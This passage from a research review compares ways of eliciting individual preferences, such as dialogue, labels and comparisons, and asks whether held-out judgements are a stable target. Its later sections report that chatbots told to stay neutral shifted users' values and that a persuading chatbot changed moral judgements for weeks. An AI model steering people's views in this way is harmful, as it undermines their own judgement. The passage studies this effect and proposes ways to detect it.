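Dialogue predicted participants' judgements better than labels did in the grid study, and worse in the car study. It needed far fewer examples in both studies but didn't save time. At the participants' average pace, 30 labels took about eight minutes in the grid study, roughly half as long as the dialogue, and about seven minutes in the car study, well under half as long. A participant could have labelled almost 60 grid cases in the 16 minutes the dialogue took, and the study doesn't show how well a network trained on 60 labels would have predicted. However, participants labelled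 the cases after the dialogue, when they already knew the task well, so people new to it might take longer.

The networks' inputs also differed between the two studies. In the car study, the input was 26 numbers describing the dilemma, so the network only had to learn how much each one mattered to the person. In the grid study, the input was the positions of agents, apples and garbage at each step. To predict the judgement of someone who cares whether the agent picks up garbage before apples, the network first had to discover that pattern, whereas the participant could mention it to the dialogue system.

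Results from another kind of network support this explanation. When the researchers gave networks pictures of the car dilemmas instead of the 26 numbers, the individual networks' accuracy fell from 79% to 67%, but a network trained on everyone's pictures and labels still reached 77%.

Pooling people's labels worked for the car dilemmas because people agreed more about them than about respect. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people and corrects for chance, was 0.46 for the car dilemmas and 0.34 for respect. The pooled network in the grid study did no better than chance, even with 630 labels. One person's labels predicted another's poorly when the two meant different things by "respectful".

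The car result is strong evidence that labels can predict better than dialogue, but the gap may be smaller now. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and a current one might predict much better from the same conversation, while the small networks would score the same. The study also covers only 180 test judgements, 20 from each of nine participants.

### Comparisons and the choice of predictor

OPEN's results show how much the predictor matters. Handa and colleagues had 39 to 48 people in each condition, who answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs. GPT-4 handled the language, and either GPT-4 or a statistical model made the predictions:

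| Questions | GPT-4 predicts | Statistical model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Open questions written by GPT-4** | Far better than either kind of comparison | Not possible |
| **Comparisons written by GPT-4** | Poor | Worse than OPEN's comparisons |
| **Comparisons chosen by OPEN** | Poor | Best overall |

Open questions lead to the most accurate predictions by a wide margin when GPT-4 makes all the predictions, but OPEN's comparisons do best when each kind of question is paired with the best predictor available. The statistical model predicted better than GPT-4 from the same sequence of OPEN questions, so GPT-4 was not using all the information in the choices.

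The study therefore does not establish that comparisons reveal more than open answers. That would require a predictor that can use both equally well, and OPEN's statistical model cannot read free text. The test also suited comparisons, because participants chose between two articles in both parts of the study. In the GATE experiment, which favoured open questions, participants gave a yes-or-no answer to each article. Ranking the methods by final accuracy might also give a different order, because OPEN's score measures improvement and GPT-4 may have started with better guesses.

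Language was important even in OPEN. Its predictions were significantly worse when participants saw the features of each option as a list of numbers with a key, without a question in ordinary language. One participant reported being "thoroughly confused" before working out what to click.

The calculation behind OPEN's questions also improved its predictions. GPT-4's own comparisons led to worse predictions, even when the answers went into the same statistical model. Participants initially thought GPT-4's comparisons covered their preferences well, but they rated that coverage much lower after seeing the test articles.

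### One model asking and predicting

In most interview studies, one model both writes the questions and makes the predictions. A poor score can then mean that the questions were bad or that the model misused good answers. A high score may depend on the pairing, if a model's questions tend to elicit information in a form that the same model can easily use. To separate these effects, researchers need to test every question-writing model with every predicting model, as Handa and colleagues partly did.

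The GATE researchers ran a smaller check with Mixtral, an open-source model from early 2024. Mixtral and GPT-4 each questioned people about what they like to read, and both models then made predictions from each set of transcripts. The two models performed about equally well as questioners and as predictors. This is some evidence that GATE's results for articles did not depend on GPT-4 reading answers to its own questions.

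Similar scores can come from very different interviews. Mixtral tended to keep asking about the first interest a person mentioned. One participant who liked post-apocalyptic fiction was still being asked about it more than ten turns later, and asked to talk about running instead. Mixtral replied by asking about articles on how running builds resilience in "post-apocalyptic scenarios or in real-world emergency preparedness".

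In another check, the researchers gave GPT-4's transcripts to GPT-4o, a newer model. Open questions still beat every alternative for articles, but their results for email addresses were weaker. GPT-4o was more easily misled by participants' mistaken answers. One participant said that an email address did not need a period after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu", which has one. From the same transcript, GPT-4o predicted that the participant would reject the address, while GPT-4 correctly predicted that they would accept it.

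### Explanations alongside judgements

Labels and conversation can be combined, because people can explain their labels. In Blair and colleagues' two studies, people explained their judgements of examples in both versions of the method. The reflective version added a discussion of which features mattered to them and which others they might consider. It scored 9 percentage points higher than the other version in the grid study (95% interval 5 to 13) and 12 points higher in the car study (95% interval 4 to 27).

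Both versions came from the same conversation with each participant. Blair and colleagues took the non-reflective version from the first part, before the discussion of features. According to their 2024 account, it also lacked the extra example that the system chose because it was unsure of the answer. In their 2025 account, they describe a baseline that used both kinds of example. If the 2024 account is right, some of the gain could come from having one more example. Either way, the reflective version had more text about the person, so a fairer control would have participants spend the same amount of time explaining more examples.

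Explanations also help without a dialogue. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) built predictors from a person's past judgements of chatbot answers. Its 32 trained annotators compared pairs of answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could prefer either answer or remain neutral. After judging, they watched a replay of their screen and explained their reasoning aloud.

The researchers collected 4,200 judgements, 100 from each annotator in each task. From each 100, they set aside 40 as possible examples and tested predictions on the other 60. A language model received between one and eight examples, then predicted first whether the annotator would have a preference and, if so, which answer they would choose. The researchers tried four models that were already old by July 2026: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova Premier.

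| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgements and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past judgements and a record of on-screen behaviour | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

These figures are averages across the four models and, except in the top row, across the different numbers of examples. Adding spoken reasons improved predictions by 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness, compared with past judgements alone. The record of on-screen behaviour, such as clicks and the order in which annotators read things, made predictions worse. Collecting the reasons took roughly five times as long per item as collecting that record.

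The best setting used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken reasons. It scored 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% for the same model with no information about the annotator. Its scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked it from 64 settings after seeing all their results on the test items.

To check whether the predictors had learned about the individual, He and colleagues replaced each person's examples with those of other annotators. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the personal examples carried a small amount of information about the person. On average, though, the predictors did not reliably beat a baseline that always guesses the annotator's most common answer.

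The hardest cases were those in which an annotator disagreed with the majority. A predictor that always sides with the majority gets all of these wrong, whereas the personal predictors got 37% right on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. He and colleagues treat this as evidence that the predictors do predict individual judgements. However, these scores are only slightly better than the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three possible answers.

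Accuracy on helpfulness, averaged over all settings, ranged from 39% to 66% across annotators. People who often chose "neutral" were much harder to predict on that task. A "neutral" label can mean that two answers are equally good, equally bad or good in different ways. An interviewer could ask which was meant, although the study did not test follow-up questions.

### Repeating GATE with newer models

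Hyk and Saisubramanian reran GATE in 2026 to compare it with CLIPR, their method that turns a conversation into written rules. They averaged the results over Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano, all much newer than GATE's original model. In the main tests, Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in place of human participants and answered questions based on a fixed list of preferences.

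The tests involved kitchen requests, places to put household objects, and items for a robot to fetch. For each request, several actions were acceptable but only one matched the simulated user's preferences:

| Method | Kitchen | Tidying | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CLIPR:** conversation turned into rules, with later feedback | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| **GATE:** conversation transcript | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
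| **Worked examples with the correct answers** | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| **TidyBot:** labelled examples turned into rules | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| **CIPHER:** preferences inferred from corrections | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| **No information about the user** | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

CIPHER came in two versions, and the table shows the better one. CLIPR had the highest average on every test, but in the kitchen it led worked examples by only half a percentage point. Kitchen scores for those two methods varied by 9 to 14 points between models, so the two effectively tied. For kitchen requests, ten labelled examples were about as useful as CLIPR's conversation and feedback, and clearly more useful than GATE's transcript.

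For fetching, worked examples did no better than having no information, while both methods that began with a conversation did far better. The simulated user had strict rankings, such as Coke first, then Pepsi, Sprite and orange soda. An example in which the user picks Coke doesn't show whether they would prefer Pepsi or Sprite when there is no Coke. Eleven examples could not cover every ranking, but a user can state a whole ranking in one sentence.

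Hyk and Saisubramanian attribute CLIPR's lead over GATE to its explicit rules. The comparison does not isolate the effect of those rules, because CLIPR could also revise them in response to feedback during the test, while GATE had only its original transcript. Giving both methods the same feedback would show how much of the gap comes from using explicit rules.

The researchers also ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30. Everyone tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER in random order. CLIPR and GATE could ask up to five open questions about kitchen preferences. The test had 14 scenarios like those used to prepare the questions and 41 that differed from them, for example by involving new objects or moving out of the kitchen altogether:

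| | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14 similar scenarios** | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| **41 different scenarios** | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

On the similar scenarios, CLIPR led GATE by the equivalent of about two of the 14 cases, which was statistically significant. On the different scenarios, the gap between them was less than one case out of 41, and only CLIPR's lead over CIPHER was significant. Participants rated CLIPR as less effortful and less frustrating than the other two methods.

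The human study also does not clearly test predictions against held-out labels, because every scenario had a preset correct answer and the researchers kept the preference profile fixed across the methods. The scores appear to measure how well each method recovered that profile rather than how well it predicted separate judgements by the participants.

GATE did much better with a simulated user on the same scenarios. It scored 100% on the similar ones, ahead of CLIPR's 94.6%, and 96.3% on the others, just behind CLIPR's 97.6%. The simulated user had up to 15 turns with GATE, compared with five questions for the human participants, and was told never to invent or contradict a preference. Either difference could explain why GATE scored 30 points lower with people on the similar scenarios. A raw transcript seems to work very well when the answers are complete and consistent, but real people may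 not give such answers.

In the original GATE study, methods that did well with simulated users also tended to do well with real people on the article and email address tasks, but not on moral questions. Testing on simulated users is therefore a reasonable way to screen methods for some tasks, but it cannot show which method predicts real people best.

### When each approach has the advantage

At the pace of Blair and colleagues' participants, a person can provide about 18 to 21 labels in five minutes, though the number depends on the task. That may be plenty for a predictor with only a few quantities to estimate but far too few for one that has to learn what matters from raw data. A system that already has a long record of someone's decisions may not need an interview to collect the basics.

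More labels help only if the predictor can use them. In He and colleagues' study, increasing the number of examples from one to four raised average accuracy by about six points on harmlessness and three on helpfulness, but increasing it from four to eight added almost nothing. Models that learn from examples in a prompt may therefore stop improving early, while a separately trained network can keep improving with more labels. This is one reason a language model's score on labels may understate how well labels can predict preferences.

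Eliciting each person's preferences is useful only when people differ. Across the three GATE tasks, answers to the average question had 0.77 bits of variation, roughly what a 77-to-23 split produces. With that split, always predicting the more common answer would be right 77% of the time, so any elicitation method could add at most 23 percentage points. Pooling people's labels is likely to be cheaper than interviewing each person if they agree even more. But pooling can leave a predictor no better than chance when people disagree because they use a word such as "respectful" differently.

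The advantage of conversation is clearest when nobody knows in advance which features matter. Participants in the grid study mentioned 12 features, including whether an agent was reciprocating another's behaviour and whether it entered an orchard while the owner was away. A designer could easily leave these out of a list. Once the features are known, labels and comparisons become more attractive because they show what people choose when the features conflict.

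Blair and colleagues similarly conclude that individual dialogue works well when preferences vary, examples are few, problems are complex and features are unknown, while pooled labels suit the opposite conditions. Their two studies differed in several of these conditions at once, so they cannot show which one matters most. An experiment could vary the conditions separately, for instance by giving the networks in the grid study the 12 features that participants had named.

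Blair and colleagues also propose combining the two approaches by using the dialogue predictor to label extra cases, then training an ordinary network on them. The network could make millions of judgements with little compute and without asking the person for more labels. But it would also learn the dialogue predictor's mistakes, which would be frequent at 65% to 68% accuracy, so the person would still need to label some of the cases.

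## Are the held-out judgements a stable target?

In the earlier sections, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the person's label. But people sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, so a prediction can reflect someone's preferences well and still miss the label. A conversation about someone's preferences may also change the labels they give afterwards, in which case a predictor can match labels that the person would not have given without the conversation.

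### Retest consistency and normalised accuracy

Retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. Park and colleagues' participants retook the General Social Survey after two weeks and repeated 79.5% of their answers. It seems unfair to expect a predictor to match people better than they match themselves, so one correction is to divide its accuracy by their retest consistency:

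$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{retest consistency}}$$

The predictor that used only interviews was right 69.4% of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.87. This sounds as if the interview captured 87% of what there was to learn about each person. But always giving the most common answer earns 0.75 with no knowledge of the individual. A stricter measure counts only the progress from that baseline towards the retest consistency:

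$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{baseline}}{\text{retest consistency}-\text{baseline}}$$

| Predictor | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most common answer** | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| **Demographics** | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| **Interview** | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| **Interview and survey answers** | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| **The same person two weeks later** | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

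By this measure, interviews close half of the gap and the combination closes two thirds. Demographics close almost none of it, even though their score of 0.76 seems high.

The result also depends on whether researchers divide accuracy by consistency before or after averaging across people. Suppose a predictor is 60% accurate for someone who repeats their own answers 60% of the time, and 80% accurate for someone who always repeats them. Dividing the average accuracy by the average consistency gives 0.875, while averaging the two people's ratios gives 0.9. The second method gives more credit for matching inconsistent people, so a study should report which one it used.

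### Why a predictor can beat the retest

A predictor's normalised accuracy can exceed 1. This is because a retest compares two answers from the person, either of which may be a slip, while the predictor's answer is compared with only one of them.

Suppose each question has two options, and the person has a settled answer that they give with probability *q* on each occasion. If slips on the two occasions are independent, the answers match when both are settled or both are slips. The retest consistency *r* is therefore

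$$r=q^2+(1-q)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}$$

For someone who repeats 80% of their answers, *q* is about 0.89. A predictor that always gave the person's settled answer would match 89% of the labels, for a normalised accuracy of 1.11.

Having more than two options changes little. If slips scatter over many options, two slips rarely land on the same one, and *q* approaches the square root of *r*, which is still 0.89. If this model described the General Social Survey, the best possible score would be around 89%, and the combined predictor's 72.8% would be about 0.82 of that maximum instead of 0.92.

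The model assumes that settled answers exist, that they don't change between tests, that slips are equally likely on every question, and that a slip on one occasion doesn't affect the next. If any of these is false, the same 80% can imply a very different limit:

| What produces a retest consistency of 80% | Best expected score against the first labels |
|---|---|
| Independent slips, equally likely on every question | 89% |
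| Firm answers to 60% of questions, coin tosses on the rest | 80% |
| Coin tosses throughout, with 60% of answers repeated from memory | 50% |
| No slips, but a real change of mind on 20% of questions | 100% |

Errors that persist between tests make people look more consistent than their views are. The person in the third row has no settled view, but repeating remembered answers makes them look as reliable as the person in the first row. A longer delay between the tests reduces this problem but also gives people more time to change their minds.

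Some persistent errors are predictable. If a reader always takes "football" to mean the American game, the mistake affects both tests, and a predictor could learn it from the conversation. The predictor would then match labels that don't reflect what the reader would enjoy.

Correlations need a similar correction. Spearman's formula divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

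$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of person}\times\text{reliability of predictor}}}$$

On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' combined predictor had a correlation of 0.64 with participants' answers, which Spearman's correction raised to 0.74. Participants' retest correlation was 0.76. Dividing 0.64 by 0.76 would have given 0.84, which is too high because it corrects for participants' inconsistency twice. Spearman's formula also assumes independent errors, so the result would be distorted if participants repeated their earlier answers from memory.

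### Choosing who gets a kidney

A single retest can't distinguish someone who makes occasional mistakes from someone who has no settled view. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, therefore asked people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their details varied to make the repeats harder to recognise.

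In the larger of two experiments, 52 people answered at least half of the questions. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. On three of the repeated pairs, nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and participants stuck to their usual choice more than 99% of the time. On the other three, opinion was divided, and they did so only 86% to 88% of the time. Individual consistency ranged from 50%, the lowest possible, to 100%. Only five people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

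These percentages correspond to *q* in the formula above, not to retest consistency. If everyone gave their usual answer 86% of the time, a person's two answers to the same question would match only about 76% of the time, but a predictor that always gave each person's usual answer could still reach 86% accuracy.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds on one pair, compared with 9.1 for their usual answers. Answers were less stable when a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the person's choices gave the two patients similar scores. The number of differences between the patients mattered less, since the patients in one near-unanimous pair differed on all five features.

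Someone who finds two patients equally deserving may choose differently from day to day, even if their view that the case is close never changes. A predictor could express that view with a probability of 0.5. This would get a better Brier score on average than a confident prediction, but its accuracy on such cases would still be only about 50%. Leaving close cases out of the test would raise every predictor's scores, but these cases are the most informative about where a person draws the line.

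Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. This comparison understates how consistent people are, because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and were therefore less noisy. When the researchers simulated participants who followed fixed rules without error, models of the same participant from different sessions still matched on only 89% of pairs. Much of the disagreement between models of the same person therefore came from fitting each model to so few answers.

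In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers also trained a neural network on each person's choices and tested it on other choices by the same person. Some people were less stable than the median both in their answers and in the models fitted to their sessions. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for them than for people who were more stable on both measures.

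Some of that gap is unavoidable, because no predictor can anticipate random slips in the test labels. But in three of the four sessions used for training, errors for the least stable group also increased with the number of questions since training. Slips at a constant rate would not produce this trend, so either these people's views were shifting or they were answering less carefully over time.

The more stable participants gradually relied on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues suggest two explanations. These people may have been tired and taken shortcuts, in which case an agent should follow their earlier choices. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that people need to give reasons. An agent can collect those reasons in conversation, but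 the conversation can also affect which ones come to mind.

### Do preferences exist before anyone asks?

Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when they are asked for one. Baruch Fischhoff titled a 1991 article on eliciting values "Is there anything in there?", and Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic developed the idea over several decades. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarises the view that people judge by whatever considerations are salient at the time, so their answers can change from one moment to another.

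The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. People choose *a* over *b* when they compare them directly, but give *b* the higher value on a numerical scale. If both answers came from one stored preference, they should agree apart from occasional random slips, which can't explain a consistent shift towards one option whenever the format changes.

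The opposing view is that people already have preferences and report them with some noise. The Bradley–Terry model, with its fixed scores, makes the same assumption. The clear kidney cases support this view, since people made the same choice more than 99% of the time over two weeks. So does the evidence that people can describe fairly accurately how they weigh known attributes. According to research cited in Rahman, Sadek and Desai's study of AI and values, a person's broad ranking of values usually changes slowly over years.

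The two views may fit different questions. A tennis player probably knew before the interview that they liked reading about tennis, but few people already had a view on whether a blue agent on a grid is disrespectful if it leaves garbage for others to collect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also allows for weak preferences, such as choosing *a* in 75% of contexts, which a model can reasonably learn. The right target for a predictor would then be a probability of 0.75 instead of a single correct answer.

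People can also lose track of what they preferred. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the alternative and see whether the person notices. The annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did not detect such swaps in their own preference judgements. People asked to confirm a profile may therefore approve a preference they never expressed, so their confirmation should be treated with caution. *Aligning to Illusions* recommends checking choices for consistency or having people state their criteria before they decide.

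A good interview should leave a person's later judgements unchanged if people only report preferences they already have. But if people construct their preferences, the interview can help create the judgements that researchers then use to test it.

### Signs of change after a conversation

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* includes a check on whether talking to a chatbot changes people's preferences. For each test question, the researchers compared the share of "yes" labels among people who had answered the chatbot's questions with the share among people who had written a paragraph on their own. The shares were similar, and the researchers concluded that the conversations had not shifted people's preferences.

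The check is evidence against a large shift in one direction, but it could easily miss changes in individuals. Suppose 15 of 30 readers want to read an article before the conversation. If five of them lose interest and five of the other 15 become interested, the share stays at 50% although a third of the group has changed their minds. This could well happen in an interview about personal tastes. A tennis player who has just explained why they love the sport may become keener on tennis articles, while a reader who has talked about cooking may lose interest in them. Both changes would bring the labels closer to what each person told the chatbot.

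The comparison is also imprecise, because with about 30 people per method, the share for a single question has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points. And everyone in the comparison group had written about their preferences, so the check could not detect changes that come simply from thinking about the subject. Participants in all groups also rated how much the elicitation had raised issues they hadn't considered. The chatbots' ratings were higher in the tasks about email addresses and about stealing bread than in the task about articles, so people's judgements may have had more room to change in those two tasks.

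Blair and colleagues designed their dialogue system, IRDA, to make people reconsider their judgements. In interviews after the study of respectful behaviour, five of the 21 participants said the system's suggestions had led them to rethink their definition of respect. Seven had gone back during the dialogue to reassess the examples. Others kept their original views. In the self-driving car study, one person realised they needed new factors to break ties, while another said their rules had stayed the same.

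These accounts have no control group, and people may misjudge what changed their minds, but they complicate the comparison between the two versions of IRDA. Participants labelled the test cases after discussing features with the system, and only the reflective predictor had that discussion as input. If someone adopted a suggestion about garbage and then labelled cases by it, only the reflective predictor had information about why. Part of its 9-point advantage could therefore come from predicting changes that the dialogue caused. Blair and colleagues point out that reflection also helped with participants whose opinions were fixed, so such changes are unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

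### *Deflecting the Value Compass*

A controlled experiment from September 2026 gives clearer evidence that a chat can change people's answers. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) recruited 200 US adults and measured their values three times in one session. Each time, participants read about someone's real dilemma, wrote advice and then rated how similar they felt to people in short descriptions. One dilemma concerned a better-paid job in a city where the person's partner didn't want to live.

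Before writing their second piece of advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers prompted the models to help people think without recommending anything, and the prompt did not mention any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The main measure was how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as caring for others. The researchers estimated the effect of the conversation as

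$$\tau=(\bar y_{2}-\bar y_{1})_{\text{chat}}-(\bar y_{2}-\bar y_{1})_{\text{control}}$$

where *ȳ*<sub>1</sub> and *ȳ*<sub>2</sub> are a group's average scores after the first and second dilemmas, with statistical adjustments for differences between the dilemmas and questionnaires. Subtracting the control group's change removes the effects of writing advice and answering the questionnaire twice. Replacing *ȳ*<sub>2</sub> with the average after the third dilemma shows whether the effect lasted:

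| Model | Shift towards personal values, on a six-point scale | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| **Claude** | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| **Gemini** | 0.31 | 0.37 |

After the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. The third stage took about six minutes, so most of the shift had faded within a single task. The shift came mainly from higher ratings for achievement and power, and ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

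The shifts are moderate, similar to those from earlier experiments that deliberately named or challenged people's values. Participants' ratings of the AI did not reliably predict how far they had shifted, so they would have had trouble spotting the influence from how good the conversation seemed. Their advice also contained more words and ideas from their own chat than from another person's chat with the same model about the same dilemma.

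The experiment doesn't directly show that interviews distort held-out labels. It measured abstract values, and the researchers did not score whether the advice favoured personal or social interests. The models also raised considerations about someone else's problem, whereas an elicitation chatbot mainly asks about the person. IRDA's suggestions are closer to what the models did than GATE's open questions are. The chat took several minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra time to think may have caused some of the shift. Even so, Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile made straight after a conversation may partly reflect what it brought to mind.

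Some effects last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe another 2026 experiment, by Teng and colleagues, in which a chatbot deliberately tried to change people's moral judgements. Five minutes of conversation shifted those judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. An elicitation chatbot doesn't normally try to change judgements, but the result shows that a short conversation can have a lasting effect.

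### How to detect a shift

Researchers can't tell from labels gathered just after a conversation whether the conversation changed them. Suppose a reader would normally reject two articles about tennis, but accepts both after talking about the sport for five minutes. The predictor correctly predicts that the reader will accept both, and it matches 12 of the reader's 16 labels, so the researchers report 75% accuracy. If the reader had labelled the articles a week earlier, the same predictions would have matched only 10 labels, or 62.5%.

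Three additions to a study can help:

| Addition | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Random assignment to a conversation or none** | Whether conversations shift the average label | Individual changes that cancel out |
| **Labels before and after** | How many people change their answers | Changes that people suppress to stay consistent |
| **A retest days or weeks later** | Whether the change lasts | The cause, if other events also changed people's views |

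If 26% of answers change after a conversation, most of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. A control group that labels the same cases twice without a conversation shows how much inconsistency to expect. If 20% of its answers change, the conversation accounts for an extra six percentage points, although the data can't show which individual answers it changed.

People who label the same cases twice may remember their first answers. Rahman and colleagues avoided this by splitting the questionnaire into three equivalent parts and using a different part each time. A preference study could do the same by having each reader label a random eight of 16 articles before the conversation and the other eight afterwards. The predictor would receive only the transcript and predict all 16 labels. Higher agreement with the later labels, averaged over many readers, would suggest that the conversation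 had shifted people's judgements towards what they said in it. The early articles might prompt readers to mention related topics, but this would help the predictor with the early labels and so reduce the measured difference.

Researchers also have to decide what the control group does. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion in spoken conversations of up to 12 minutes, control participants recorded their own views on the topic without talking to a model. Comparing the other groups with them separates the model's influence from the effect of thinking an issue through. A comparison with a control group that does nothing measures both effects together, which is more useful for finding out whether an interview as a whole changes the labels.

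A later retest shows whether a change in the predictor's agreement with the person's labels lasts. If agreement is 65% before the conversation, 75% just after it and 65% a month later, the conversation raised the score only temporarily. If agreement is still 75% after a month, the change has lasted, but it could be because the person understands better or because they were persuaded.

### Clarification or influence?

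Blair and colleagues see changes in a person's views during a dialogue as part of its purpose, because reflection helps people turn general values into definite preferences. Suppose someone calls an agent respectful without noticing that it leaves garbage for the others, then decides that the garbage matters when the system mentions it. The system has clarified their view if they would have decided the same after noticing the garbage themselves, but has influenced it if they would have treated any feature the system mentioned as important.

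Researchers could test this by randomizing the order of the suggestions. One group might hear about garbage first and then stealing apples, and another group the reverse. If people reach similar conclusions in either order, the dialogue is probably helping them apply values they already hold. If each group's labels follow whichever feature it heard about first, the system's choice of topic is determining their answers.

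If people's judgements tend to change in the same direction, that is a warning sign of improper influence. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, all three models moved people towards personal values on average, although the researchers had told the models to stay neutral. But a shared direction doesn't prove improper influence, since many people can overlook the same relevant fact. Someone who changes their mind after learning that a flight has a 14-hour layover has a good reason, even if everyone else does the same.

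A person's changed judgement can last, or they can approve of it, even if the conversation didn't clarify their preferences. Teng and colleagues' participants were still affected two weeks after a chatbot set out to persuade them, and people in choice blindness experiments can accept preferences they never expressed. There is better evidence of clarification if the person can explain what they had overlooked and, weeks later, still applies the new consideration to fresh cases without consulting the transcript. The evidence is stronger if they also stand by the change after learning how the conversation produced it.

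Which labels to use therefore depends on why the judgements changed. If a conversation revealed a consideration that the person now endorses, labels from before it are out of date. If it only brought a topic to mind for a while, the earlier labels or a delayed set are a better guide. An agent that will act for someone over the next year should normally match the delayed labels, because it will make most of its decisions long after the interview. For a shop assistant that recommends something minutes later, labels from the same session are closer to actual use, but the assistant could benefit from a preference it had helped create.

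## What can agreement establish, and what can it not?

A predictor that matches most of a person's held-out labels might only have learned what is popular, or it might know the person well enough to choose for them. Five claims about a predictor, roughly from weakest to strongest, need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| **It matches this person on cases like these** | Enough labels from this person, on cases like the ones it will face |
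| **It knows this person, and not only people in general** | A clear lead over the same model without the person's data, or with someone else's |
| **It will hold on new kinds of case** | Labels on subjects, formats or stakes that the elicitation did not cover |
| **It shares the person's reasons** | Cases in which different reasons lead to different answers |
| **It is safe to optimise, or to let act for the person** | The person's judgements of what the system picks after searching, and evidence about the consequences |

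*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a large experiment, provides evidence on all of them. It brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person held four conversations on different subjects, each with four models side by side, without knowing which was which. The first was an off-the-shelf Llama model. The second was a copy tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third was a copy tuned on the same ratings with a record of who gave them, so that it could adapt to each person. The fourth model received a written description of the person in its prompt. Participants then rated and ranked all four.

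### Matching individuals and matching averages

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details and the person's descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. GPT-4o then ranked the four models, after reading the person's own conversations in one version and after holding its own conversations in the other.

| | Correlation with people's overall scores for the models | Average tau with the person's ranking | Named the person's favourite |
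|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulator that read the person's conversations** | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| **Simulator that held its own conversations** | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| **The person's own ratings, turned into a ranking** | – | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 are each calculated from only four data points, one per model, so they are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. The simulator with the higher correlation put the top two models in the wrong order. With a tau of 0.22, it ordered about 61% of pairs of models as the person did, compared with 79% for the person's own ratings (a tau of 0.57). The person gave those ratings in the same trial as the ranking, so the 0.57 doesn't reflect day-to-day changes of mind.

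Averaging hid a large position bias in the simulators. The one that held its own conversations ranked the model presented first as the best in 44.9% of trials and the model presented last in 7.2%. Because the researchers shuffled the order, each model benefited about equally often, so the bias largely cancelled out of the overall scores but remained in each person's ranking. Repeating each ranking with the models in different orders and averaging the results might have raised the individual scores considerably.

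The simulator's design also limits what these results show. GPT-4o was an old model when the study appeared, and it was given neither an interview with the participant nor the participant's past ratings. Kirk and colleagues describe the approach as widely used but relatively naive. In the version where the simulator held its own conversations, it also judged different text from what the participant had judged. The experiment is therefore good evidence against trusting this common kind of simulator to predict individual judgements, but weak evidence about what a current model could do with a long interview.

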